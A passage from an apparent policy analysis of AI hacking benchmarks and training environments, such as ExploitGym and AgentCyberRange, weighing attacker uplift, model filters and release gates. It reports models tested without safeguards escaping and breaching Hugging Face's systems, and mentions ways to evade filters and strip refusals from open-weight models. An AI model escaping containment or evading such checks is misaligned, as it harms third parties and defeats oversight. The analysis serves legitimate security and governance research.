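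The improvement hardly extended to an unfamiliar type of weakness. Ten of the 12 scenarios involved types that also occurred, with different details, in the training machines, and the trained model succeeded in every attempt at those. It succeeded in only 2 of 10 attempts at a type the team had deliberately left out of training. Gemma 4, a larger open-weight model from Google, succeeded in all 10 without any of this training. With continued training, success on new machines eventually fell in every version of the experiment while success on the training machines stayed high, a sign that the model was learning the peculiarities of its environment.

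Here too the uplift depends on the attacker. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the open-weight model that served as the teacher, succeeded in 99.2% of test attempts, so an attacker able to run it would not succeed more often with the trained model. But it needs about 160 GB of memory, while the trained model needs 8 GB. For an attacker limited to one consumer graphics card, the best alternative tested was Gemma 4 at 80.8%, so the uplift was 12.5 percentage points.

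Normann and colleagues released their trained models, data and code. They argue that organisations with sensitive systems need agents they can run themselves, because using a commercial model means sending details of those systems to another company. Attackers would also benefit from running the agents themselves, since no provider could refuse their requests or notice a pattern of misuse.

### Practice on real programs

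CTF challenges may be a poor guide to more realistic environments. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) state in *CyberForge* that skills learned on these idealised tasks transfer poorly to real software. The team, which includes researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, planted 1,034 flaws in 80 open-source projects and confirmed each one with an input that triggered it. They then trained models to repair such flaws and tested the models on 150 other flaws from 24 projects.

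The gains ranged from 3.3 to 14.7 points, and all the training ran on a single H200 processor. Gemma 4 rose from 58.0% to 72.7% when it learned from a stronger OpenAI model's repairs, and to 64.7% when it learned only from its own successful repairs. The
second gain is hard to distinguish from chance on 150 tasks. On another test, which used programming languages absent from the training, the model trained on its own repairs improved by only 0.2 points. This is much weaker evidence that the environment alone improves a model than Normann's team obtained.

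*CyberForge* measured repair, so its figures do not estimate help to attackers. But the collection includes an input that triggers each flaw, and producing such inputs is also part of an attacker's work. Lbath and colleagues released the code and data because, they argue, defenders lack material to train with and must fix every flaw, while an attacker needs only one. Publishing a realistic collection can show people how to break into programs that are in use, but this one avoids that problem because its flaws are artificial.

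### What the scores leave out

A higher score on hacking challenges can overstate what a model has learned. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that CTF-Dojo accepted an attempt as training material if it produced the right flag, without checking how the agent got it. If an agent stumbled on the flag through a mistake in the challenge's setup, the attempt would count as a success, and a model trained on it would learn something useless against anyone else's computer.

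Training and test challenges may also overlap. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) warns that researchers draw both from the same pool of competitions, and calls for standard rules to keep them apart. Zhuo's team removed three overlapping challenges from CTF-Dojo and excluded from Cyber-Zero all write-ups of competitions used in the tests. This addresses the material they added, but it can't remove solutions the original models had read before the experiment, and some of the gain may come from the models learning to use what they already knew.

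A CTF also tells the agent where to look. In Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, agents received either a specific target or the whole web domain that hosted nine challenges. When given the whole domain, they no longer solved all nine, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much, because they moved around the site without following up promising leads. An attacker facing a real company starts with something more like the whole domain, so practice on isolated challenges leaves out part of the job. That part is apparently not very expensive, since each success on the whole domain still cost only $1 to $10.

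Test gains can also understate the help to attackers, though these objections mostly suggest that they exaggerate it. A test can't show improvement in a model that already passes it. In Normann's experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in every attempt, so no training environment could have raised its score.

### RAND's people and agents

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned a RAND study by Aguirre and colleagues to measure how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted challenges in network operations, taking over operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. The researchers linked these challenges into three complete attacks. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

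Access to AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed an attack. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among participants with a technical background. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, though this difference was not significant either. AI helped most on the first tasks of each attack, and the researchers think it gave novices basic skills and the motivation to continue. Safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI met refusals, and 40% of that half had to ask at least three more times.

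A statistically insignificant result from a trial this size does not rule out a substantial effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the participants were novices, about 39 in each group, and that 20% completed the easiest attack without AI and 38% with it. The standard error of the difference would be about 10 points, so the 18-point difference would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance.

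By the time RAND published the trial, in May 2026, the chatbots in it were out of date. In June, Sperisen and colleagues reported giving the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. Human participants had been allowed eight hours. The agent took under an hour for each challenge and cost less than $20 for the whole set. Its instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the person running it did little more than deal with processes that had stopped responding. RAND concluded that anyone who could install Claude Code could now carry out attacks of this kind.

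That very large change did not come from RAND releasing a training environment. But the June comparison was not a second randomised trial. The models were newer, the chatbots had become agents that could act on their own, and RAND's researchers were using them instead of novices, so the result cannot show how much each change contributed. In at least one case, a model also saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the target, so some of the times and costs may be too low. Sperisen and colleagues say that future tests should include defenders who can detect and counter an attack.

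### A comparison that would isolate the environment

Neither RAND study measured what an attacker gains when someone publishes an environment, because neither gave one group of attackers an extra environment to train in. The first study varied people's access to AI, and the second replaced people with an agent. The training experiments did vary the training, but they mainly compared the trained model with the same model before training, not with the best alternative.

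A suitable experiment would start with the strongest model that anyone can download on the planned release date. Two teams with comparable skills and the same computing budget would try to improve it. Both could use everything already public, including older environments and write-ups, but only one team, chosen at random, would also receive the new environment. The difference in their agents' performance on unfamiliar targets would be the environment's uplift for that model. Repeating the experiment with an older model would show whether the environment helps more or less as models improve.

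The choice of targets would matter as much as the choice of teams. If both agents faced more CTF puzzles, the result would be weak evidence about real attacks, for the reasons above. The test would be more informative if the targets had several machines and an active defence, and were built by people with no connection to the environment. The researchers would need to record whether each attack succeeded, how long it took, what it cost and whether it was detected.

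This would be a large undertaking. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 30% at the usual level of significance, each agent would have to attempt about 1,250 independent tasks. The three collections used to test CTF-Dojo contain 323 tasks in total. Giving both agents the same tasks would reduce the number needed, but each team would also have to repeat its training several times, since one lucky run could account for a difference of a few points. Involving human attackers would make the study larger still, because a whole team of them would count as only one observation. RAND's 157 participants would make about 39 teams of four.

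The experiment would also create a risk. To learn what a determined attacker could do with an environment, a laboratory would have to train the best attacking agent it could. It would then have to prevent other people from getting that agent, even if the environment was harmless enough to publish.

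## ExploitGym: a benchmark built from real vulnerabilities

CTF puzzles and planted flaws leave some doubt about how an agent would fare against software that people depend on. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 898 tasks built from known vulnerabilities. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs such as FFmpeg, which processes video, and OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic. Another 185 are in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 are in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

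The ExploitGym team includes researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though its academic members designed the benchmark. The team published the code, while the AI companies controlled who could use their strongest models for this kind of work. ExploitGym is therefore a good case for studying what happens when developers restrict access to the model instead of the environment.

### From a crash to an exploit

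At first, many vulnerabilities only let an attacker crash a program. An exploit uses the flaw to cause specific harm, such as reading a protected file. Each ExploitGym task gives the agent the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, causing a crash or something similar. The agent then has two hours to find a way to run code with privileges it should not have. To prove success, it must retrieve a new flag that the system generates and stores where the agent cannot normally reach it.

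Obtaining the flag does not count as a success on its own, because the agent may have used a different flaw. An AI judge reads the record of the attack and decides whether the agent exploited the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues compared two such judges with human experts on 58 attacks. A judge running GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58, and one running Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56, wrongly accepting the other two. Only the Claude judge assessed the attacks by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not on general release. At that error rate, about 5 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would have exploited a different flaw, too few to change the overall findings.

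Testers can switch two standard defences on or off for each type of target. One common defence places a program's contents at random memory addresses so that an attacker cannot predict where anything is. Another isolates the part of V8's memory that holds a web page's objects, so that a flaw there does not give an attacker access to the rest of the browser.

The programs, flaws and defences are real, but the attacker's situation is not. The agent knows which flaw to use, can reset the target after a failed attempt and faces nobody who might notice it. V8 runs without the rest of the browser, and there are no Windows, iPhone or Android targets. In Hicks and colleagues' terms, the gap between ExploitGym and real attacks is small in the software and large in what the agent knows and can do. Measuring realism by the share of genuine code would give ExploitGym a nearly perfect score and miss most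 of these differences.

### Results with the defences off and on

Wang and colleagues ran the main experiment with the defences off, then turned them on and had each model repeat the tasks it had solved. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 898.

| Model | Flags captured | Successes through the intended flaw | Successes repeated with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
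| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

With the defences on, Mythos Preview lost 71% of its successes and GPT-5.5 lost 83%. Every model below GPT-5.4 lost all of them. Mythos Preview kept the largest share of its successes in V8 (17 of 38), compared with 25 of 107 in ordinary programs and 3 of 12 in the kernel. GPT-5.5 kept the largest share in the kernel (8 of 22), compared with 10 of 71 in ordinary programs and 3 of 27 in V8.

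Some of the drop from 157 successes to 45 may be chance, since an agent that solves a hard task once will not always solve it again. In a separate test reported by *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from Berkeley RDI, the university centre that led the project, Mythos Preview had 127 successes in two hours and 204 in six. Its two-hour result was 30 lower than the 157 it reached in the same time in the main experiment. That gap is far smaller than the drop to 45, so the defences must account for most of the drop. Mythos Preview might also have exceeded 45 with the defences on, because the models got no second attempt at tasks they had failed the first time.

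The scores depend on persistence as well as skill. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6 and, according to the records, often gave up early after deciding that a flaw was unusable. Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after half an hour, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks after six hours. One pass through the benchmark with GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task, or about $31,000 in all. A laboratory with a small budget could therefore cut its runs short and underestimate what a patient attacker would achieve.

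Mythos Preview captured 69 flags through flaws other than the intended one, and GPT-5.5 captured 90. Usually the agent found a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. Less often, it abandoned the given flaw as a dead end and searched the program for others. Wang and colleagues treat this as an important sign of ability.

Using real programs also complicates any review of the environment before release. Old versions of these programs contain flaws that the benchmark's designers did not choose and may not know about. A reviewer could check all 898 entries and still not know everything an agent could find or practise on. An abstract simulator such as CyberBattleSim does not have this problem, because it contains only the vulnerabilities somebody wrote into it.

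### Scores since May

The May results are already out of date. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a 42.4% success rate on ExploitGym for the new model without production safeguards. It also lists 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model for security work, and 30.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On 898 tasks, 42.4% would be about 381 successes, compared with the 239 tasks that all the models together had solved in May, even with the six-hour runs included.

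These percentages are not directly comparable with the May results. GPT-5.5 solved 13.4% of the tasks in May, but Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported 25.95% for the same model in June, presumably because the time allowed, the instructions or the scoring had changed. Any threshold expressed as an ExploitGym score would have to specify all three, or a developer could cross it, or stay below it, by changing the test.

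OpenAI was also concerned that its models might have read about the older vulnerabilities during training. It built a fresh version of ExploitBench, another exploit benchmark, using vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the fresh version, while Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%. Contamination may explain part of the difference, but the newer vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, and the two versions may score attempts differently.

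### CyberGym and ExploitBench

ExploitGym grew out of CyberGym, a 2025 benchmark of 1,507 tasks from 188 software projects. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), Wang's group in Berkeley and Schiller's in Germany were separately planning to test exploitation when one of CyberGym's creators gave a talk at Schiller's institute.

In CyberGym, the agent has to produce an input that triggers a described flaw. In ExploitGym, the agent is given that input and has to turn it into a working exploit. Scores reported by Neowin show that this is much harder. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on CyberGym, about three times its score on ExploitGym.

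Most of ExploitGym's tasks in ordinary programs come from CyberGym, which already supplied a working copy of each program and an input that triggers its flaw. CyberGym's copies check for memory errors and stop at the first one, so an attack cannot continue past the crash. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the programs without that check and added flags, defences and scoring. CyberGym was already part of the baseline for these tasks, so ExploitGym added only the step from crash to exploit.

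ExploitBench is smaller and more detailed than ExploitGym. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 patched flaws in V8. It divides the path from a flaw to full control of V8 into 16 abilities and checks each one automatically, without an AI judge. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that the normal defences remain on.

*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 of ExploitBench's 41 cases, or 51%. In ExploitGym with defences on, it succeeded on only 17 of the 185 V8 tasks, or 9%.

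Both figures are for real flaws in V8, with defences on. ExploitBench took its flaws from a tracker of V8 exploits, gave agents the fix for each flaw, and allowed several attempts. ExploitGym withheld the fix by default, and many of its V8 flaws came from automated testing, which often turns up crashes that nobody can exploit. Agents' success can therefore differ at least fivefold between benchmarks that both use real vulnerabilities in real software. A measure of realism would need to record how the flaws were selected and what the agent was told.

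ExploitBench also shows how quickly such a test can lose its value. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* listed it and ExploitGym among the new benchmarks on which models still scored well below the maximum. Astra reached the maximum on ExploitBench three months later.

### What the team published and why

Elie Bursztein, a co-author at Google, lists Wang and colleagues' paper on his website as a publication of NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, and links to a GitHub repository. According to the newsletter kenhuangus, a secondary source, the repository's code carries the Apache 2.0 licence, and version 1.0 contains 869 of the 898 tasks. That licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the software, even commercially, and does not forbid training an agent with it.

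The 29 missing tasks are about 3% of the total. Old software is often difficult to package, so their absence is not evidence that anyone judged them too dangerous. Wang and colleagues hid the fixes from agents to imitate the conditions of a real attack, and testers can supply them by changing a setting.

The paper's ethics statement gives three main reasons for considering the benchmark safe to use. All the data came from public sources, the software's maintainers had fixed every flaw before it entered the benchmark, and the experiments took place under programmes for approved security researchers. The statement also describes benefits to defenders, who need to know which flaws are dangerous and whether their protections work.

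The first reason is correct that the vulnerabilities came from public records, but the team added material for some flaws and removed it for others. Some flaws had no public input that would trigger them, so the team had Claude Opus 4.6 write one and then checked it by hand. Some of the kernel flaws came from a Google competition whose entrants had published complete exploits. The team reduced these to inputs that trigger the flaw without completing the attack, though the original exploits are still public.

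The second reason limits immediate harm, but a fix protects only the people who install it. Some computers run old versions for years, and exploits for those versions would still work on them. The benchmark gives attackers a good place to develop such exploits, though it does not supply them. How much this helps an attacker depends on how hard it would be to set up the same vulnerable programs from public records. An expert could do that for one flaw but would find it tedious for hundreds.

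The statement has a separate rule for discoveries. If testing reveals an unknown vulnerability or a new technique, the team will withhold the material until a fix is available or the standard 90-day disclosure period has passed. This gives maintainers time to act, but the team could publish after 90 days even if no fix existed.

The rule matters because agents often turned to other flaws. Most of those flaws may be old and known, since the programs are out of date, and Wang and colleagues' analysis doesn't count the new ones. But agents can find new flaws. In OpenAI's later test on recent V8 flaws, Astra found and used two zero-days, which OpenAI is disclosing to the maintainers.

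ExploitGym also lacks a complete reference solution for every task. Wang and colleagues say this is because exploits are extremely difficult to write, and add that the missing solutions help prevent contamination. They do not present this as a safeguard against misuse. The highest possible score is therefore unknown, because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit.

An attacker will not find a ready-made exploit for most ExploitGym tasks, but could still use them to train an agent. An agent that learns by trial and error, like Normann and colleagues' model in its second stage of training, needs only a reliable signal of success, and the flag provides one. In their ethics statement, Wang and colleagues treat ExploitGym as a test and do not discuss the possibility that someone might train an agent in it. They leave the wider question of guardrails to discussions outside the paper.

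Other developers explicitly forbid or discourage training on their benchmarks. OpenCyberRange reviews every request for its PostExploitBench by hand and forbids users to train models on it. ExploitBench advises users against reinforcement learning on its benchmark, according to *exploitbench by exploitbench*, SourcePulse's summary of the project's repository. Nothing enforces that advice, and it may be meant to prevent contamination rather than misuse.

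### A gate on the models

The strictest controls in the ExploitGym experiments applied to the models. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which switch off some of the companies' safeguards for approved security researchers. The programmes remove filters, which are separate systems that inspect requests and answers while a model is in use, but they do not remove the tendency to refuse that a model learned in training. GPT-5.4 still refused 36 tasks, and GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused 23.

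ExploitGym also tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default filters switched back on, to see what an ordinary customer would experience. The filters blocked 88.2% of attempts before the agent used any tools. In the remaining attempts, the agent made an average of 4.4 requests and never got past initial exploration. GPT-5.5 produced no exploits in this test, compared with 120 when approved researchers ran it with the filters off.

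That is a strong result against someone who asks directly. But the test used only the standard instructions, so it does not show how often a determined attacker would succeed after a week of rewording the request, splitting it into harmless-looking parts or trying known ways of evading the filters.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, to verified defenders only. OpenAI's public version of Astra, launched in September, refused to write exploits even as a demonstration, but it would review code and fix flaws. OpenAI acknowledged that its checks could interrupt legitimate defensive work, and it planned to relax them for selected users.

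In an Anthropic announcement, Cheng and colleagues explain that Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits was a main reason for withholding it from general release. The same announcement calls for more public benchmarks that are realistic and difficult, and announces the open-source release of SCONE-bench, an environment for attacking smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency). Berkeley RDI likewise recommends safeguards that apply to models, namely structured access, safety filters and continued evaluation.

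A sensible argument supports this division. A model can attack thousands of targets, while an environment does nothing until somebody connects a capable agent to it. Many laboratories need the same environment to compare their results, so restricting it would make their claims about dangerous models harder to check. A company can also tighten the filters on a model it hosts, or withdraw it, but nobody can recall a downloaded benchmark.

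Approved access does not remove every danger from testing. According to Decipher, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym without their usual safeguards in July 2026 when the models escaped and breached Hugging Face's systems.

### Attackers with their own models

All of these controls depend on a company running the model on its own computers. OpenAI can inspect requests to GPT-5.5 because they pass through its servers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on a private machine, which has no filter unless that person installs one, and no provider can monitor the model's use or suspend an account. The model may still refuse because of its training, but GLM-5.1 refused fewer than 3% of the tasks, and anyone who has a model's parameters can train it to refuse less.

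The gap is particularly important for training. To improve an agent through practice, an attacker must be able to change its parameters, which usually means having a copy of them. So the people who could gain most from training agents on ExploitGym are mainly people the gate on hosted models does not apply to. The gate does keep them from using the strongest closed models as teachers. In several of the training experiments described earlier, much of the improvement came from a stronger model's successful attempts. An attacker would have to collect such attempts from an open-weight model or get past a company's filters hundreds of times.

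Publishing ExploitGym probably gave attackers very little help in May. GLM-5.1, the only open-weight model in the main results, solved 4 of the 898 tasks, and none of those 4 with the defences on. A model that succeeds so rarely also learns slowly from trial and error, because it almost never receives a reward. However, Wang and colleagues did not measure what any model could learn from the benchmark.

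That could change even if ExploitGym stays the same. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models at the level of Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months, a period that began in late November. UK AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months for open-weight models, which suggests a similar or earlier date. A model that solves 100 of the tasks instead of 4 would be rewarded often enough to learn from practice, and its owner could download the same files that were of little use in May.

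In November 2026, Anyday Security's *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* reported results for GLM-5.3, a later open-weight model from the same family. Starting with only the public advisory and the fix, the model produced at least a reproducible crash for more than 200 patched flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and the Linux kernel. For 80% of the flaws where it produced a working exploit, no public exploit existed.

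Anyday sells security services based on this work, and its headline figure counts crashes as well as exploits. A crash is roughly where an ExploitGym task begins, so the result suggests that an attacker can now reach that starting point with a free model, not that GLM-5.3 would solve 200 of the tasks. This would make the triggering inputs that ExploitGym supplies less valuable, but its large collection of working targets with automatic scoring remains valuable.

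A release rule could account for this by using the best open-weight model's score in the environment, with and without training there. ExploitGym would easily have passed such a rule in May. But the developers would have had to decide in advance whether passing with May's models was enough, or whether to estimate what the following year's models could do with the same files.

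## AgentCyberRange: enterprise-style networks released in full

An ExploitGym task ends once the agent has broken through one program's defences, but an intruder in a company network still has to find the machines that matter and reach them from there. In June 2026 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai released AgentCyberRange, a benchmark that tests both the first break-in and the spread through a network. Unlike ExploitGym, which accepted only flaws that already had a fix, AgentCyberRange also includes zero-days, and its published account does not make clear whether all of them had fixes by the time of release.

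### Fifteen applications and eight networks

The web half of the benchmark, WebExploitBench, contains 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, including WordPress (a publishing system) and ComfyUI (a tool for running AI image generators). Of these vulnerabilities, 56 were publicly known, 18 were zero-days, and the team planted the other 36 behind ordinary features of the applications, so that an agent has to explore before it can find them. To score, an agent must submit a working attack. A program checks that the attack has the required effect and then that it has the same target as a reference attack, so an agent gets no credit for exploiting a different flaw of the same type.

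The network half, PostExploitBench, has 8 networks with 156 internal machines in total. Each has 15 to 23 machines in several subnetworks, and the agent at first knows only the addresses of one or more entry points. The agent must take over as many machines as possible, leaving a file on each as proof. Only 43 of the machines are on an intended attack route, and the rest are decoys or supporting services.

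Several of these networks also have defences, which UK AISI's "The Last Ones" lacked. Some run antivirus software that removes suspicious files, and some contain honeypots, which are fake services meant to attract and expose intruders. In a few, a simulated defender reacts to repeated failed logins or noisy scanning. But the benchmark resembles a company's Linux servers more than a whole company, because it leaves out phishing, cloud accounts and the Windows domains that many companies use to manage their employees' access.

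### What the agents could do

The team tested six models, each connected to a programming agent. GPT-5.5, for example, ran in OpenAI's Codex. Each agent made three attempts of up to two hours each. The table gives average success rates without hints and with the fullest hints.

| Model | Web, no hints | Web, full hints | Networks, no hints | Networks, full hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 33.0% | 31.7% | 46.3% |
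| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 23.9% | 15.0% | 30.1% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4% | 20.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2% | 20.6% | 12.2% | 16.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 14.8% | 11.4% | 14.7% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0% | 10.0% | 5.7% | 13.0% |

The network percentages are based on few targets. GPT-5.5's 31.7% is consistent with 13 successes out of 41, which would make each target worth about 2.4 percentage points. The Claude figures exclude 12 runs in which the model refused to continue, so they measure its performance only when it didn't refuse.

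Tests with an intermediate level of hints suggest that GPT-5.5 could exploit many flaws that it could not find by itself. On the web tasks, the addresses of the vulnerable pages raised its score from 16.1% to 32.1%, and naming the type of flaw added less than a point. On the networks, a map helped very little (32.5%), while a list of specific weaknesses brought the score to 46.3%.

It was also inconsistent. Over three attempts without hints, it found 31 different web flaws, but only 17 of them more than once. It detected 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page and 11% of those six away. In the networks, agents spent many steps on machines that had no weakness. In one case they took over an internal wiki but didn't search it for the passwords that would have let them into the next system. PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for security testing, did no better on the cases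 the other agents had failed.

Agents could get around antivirus software by altering a file that it had removed. But they repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs. The score counts captured machines, so these alerts don't lower it unless a defender reacts to them.

The Fudan researchers concluded that the leading models of spring 2026 were not yet reliable autonomous attackers. In August, *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on different networks, where a full attack passes through three vulnerable machines. Kimi-K3 completed 55.7% of the attacks and GPT-5.6-Luna 23.5%. The networks are too different from Fudan's to compare the results directly, but the newer models still often stalled partway. Depending on the model, 24.5% to 47.0% of the runs that captured the first machine failed to finish.

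### The case for openness

The Fudan team argues that people outside the AI companies need open, reproducible test networks to see new dangers early. Most public benchmarks measure one skill at a time, and outsiders have access to few networks that test a whole intrusion. Ghanem described a similar shortage from inside government, saying evaluators had not seen as many suitable ranges as they might want.

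AgentCyberRange's results support the claim that isolated tests mislead. Telling GPT-5.5 which pages were vulnerable would have doubled its web score. A test that stopped at the first break-in would have missed the agents' failure to look for passwords, and a test without antivirus software would have missed their ability to get past it. All three findings matter when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

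Openness also lets people check each other's results. A company that tests its own model in a private network has a commercial interest in the result, and outsiders can't verify it. With a shared benchmark, a university can repeat the test, or run it on an open-weight model whose developer never did. Fudan's comparison tested American and Chinese models with the same instructions and limits, which companies in either country would find hard to arrange with their competitors.

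Other evidence about AI attacks may become scarcer. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* warns that investigators will learn less as attackers move away from models hosted by companies, share less in public and leave fewer traces. Security companies hold some of the remaining evidence and might not share it. People would then have to rely more on controlled tests for warnings.

Security professionals, who commonly publish attack tools as open source, also have an older argument against restrictions. Criminals can buy tools on the black market or practise on somebody else's network. Law-abiding researchers can do neither, so a restriction may hinder them more than it hinders criminals. Even *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, which would confine attacking agents to audited ranges, calls for comprehensive benchmarks of the whole attack.

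*复旦"白泽"跻身CyberGym榜单全球第二* (江, 2026), a Chinese news report on an attacking agent from the same Fudan group, describes the group's aim as using attack to strengthen defence, partly through open benchmarks. The honeypot results are a modest example of this, since they suggest that defenders can still use decoys to expose agents that can already get past simple antivirus software.

This is a strong case for letting independent researchers run the tests, but a weaker one for letting anyone download the files anonymously, since a university that receives them after an identity check can reproduce the results just as well. Open release also doesn't settle what the results mean. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) criticises benchmark researchers for treating success on a task as direct evidence of risk, and they can make that mistake with an open benchmark as easily as with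 a private one.

### What an attacker could gain

A limited search found no published criticism of AgentCyberRange, so the case against it has to rest on its design and on what people have written about similar releases.

The obvious worry is that someone could use the benchmark to train hacking agents. CAGE, the software that runs it, can start many attempts in parallel, reset every target afterwards and check the results automatically. Training an agent by trial and error requires all three. The benchmark itself can run on a single server. The team used one with 32 processor cores for all its experiments, although the models ran elsewhere.

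Open-weight models also succeed here much more often than they did on ExploitGym, where GLM-5.1 solved 4 of 898 tasks. Without hints, DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 20 of the 110 web flaws at least once in three attempts. With full hints it found 48, the same number as GPT-5.5. A model that succeeds this often receives enough rewards to learn something from practice, though nobody has published measurements of how much it would learn or whether the skill would transfer.

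The Fudan team's public GitHub repositories contain only part of each half, and the project's page directs users to Hugging Face for the complete sets. The complete network half there, OpenCyberRange's *PostExploitBench*, is subject to the manual review and the ban on training mentioned earlier. Applicants should use an institutional or organisational email address and must agree not to build other datasets from the files, pass them on or expose the vulnerable services to the internet.

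A ban on training depends on approved users keeping their word, since nobody can watch what they do on a private server. But manual review at least lets someone refuse an applicant, which a warning in a public repository does not. For the parts on GitHub, the project asks on its page only that people run agents in isolation, within the law, and against systems they own or have permission to test.

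The gate's protection depends on how hard the networks are to replace, and Jiang and colleagues have shown that software can do much of the work of building such networks. Their system starts from separate copies of vulnerable programs that are already public. An agent attacks each one and records what access the attack requires and what access it provides. Another part of the system joins compatible flaws into a chain and places them in a network, and an agent then carries out the whole attack to confirm that it works. The system produced 1,148 working networks with 287 different attack routes from 239 vulnerabilities. Setting up each candidate network and running its first test took 16 minutes on average, and 62.4% of the candidates passed.

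DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a free model, did all this. An attacker whom OpenCyberRange turned away could therefore try to build a substitute with it, but would first have to reproduce the Peking University system. The substitute would also be simpler in some respects, with one vulnerable machine in each of three layers. Still, by the earlier definition of uplift, Fudan's networks probably add less for a skilled attacker now than they did in June.

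As precautions, Jiang and colleagues used only publicly disclosed flaws and made access to their release depend on the user's role. Exploit materials, instructions and raw attack records must also go through a security review, after which the team may redact or withhold them. They also say that their 5,541 recorded attacks could help train future agents, a use that PostExploitBench's terms forbid.

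Another way to divide the material is to release the testing software separately from the targets. UK AISI published the Inspect Cyber package to make it easier for others to build hacking tests. CAGE could serve the same purpose without Fudan's vulnerable applications, and would then contain no flaws to worry about.

### The flaws that may not have been fixed

Zero-days appeal to benchmark designers because no model can have read about them during training. But the facts that make a zero-day a good test, where it is and how to trigger it, are also what an attacker would want to know.

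The Fudan researchers say in their ethics statement that they reported the zero-days in the dataset to the applications' developers and included them only after "a responsible disclosure process". In some cases they waited for a fix and then listed the flaw as a known vulnerability. They add that no exploit materials for those cases are public.

The statement covers whether the flaws were reported, but not whether they were all fixed. A disclosure process can end when a deadline passes, even without a fix. If the fixed flaws moved to the list of known vulnerabilities, the 18 that the team still calls zero-days may be the ones without a fix. Or the label may describe their status when the team found them, and developers may have since fixed them all. The researchers don't list dates, fixed versions or catalogue numbers that would settle the matter.

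| Group of flaws | Reported to developers | Fixed before release |
|---|---|---|
| The 18 listed as zero-days | Yes | Not stated |
| Former zero-days listed as known vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Unknown flaws that agents found during testing | Not stated | Not stated |

Strictly speaking, a flaw stops being a zero-day once the developers know about it, but an unfixed flaw is no less dangerous to users. Three of the 18 flaws are in WordPress, and the rest are in five other applications.

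Access to the web half matters most here, but the project's page does not give the conditions for it. The page says that the complete set is on Hugging Face and that the GitHub version is a subset, but it does not list the flaws in the subset. During the experiments, the hints named the vulnerable pages and the types of flaw, and the scoring relied on reference attacks. Anyone with a complete working copy probably has much of that information too. The network half has this problem too, because the intended solution to one task ends with a newly discovered flaw in a file-management program.

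It is less clear how the researchers handled flaws that the agents discovered themselves. While testing ComfyUI, GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw that lets an attacker write files where the program should not allow, and possibly gain control of the service. ComfyUI has more than 115,000 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of its popularity. The researchers confirmed by hand that the flaw was new and exploitable. They named the program and described the flaw in general terms, but did not say whether they had told ComfyUI's developers. They committed to first reporting zero-days "included in the dataset", but this flaw was not among those listed in the benchmark.

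In August 2026 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published an advisory on several ComfyUI vulnerabilities that version 0.28.0 fixes. The most serious lets an outsider read certain files and check whether others exist, which does not match the file-writing flaw. A limited search found no advisory describing that flaw. This is weak evidence that it went unreported, because developers often fix problems without announcing them, and the Fudan team may have written to them privately.

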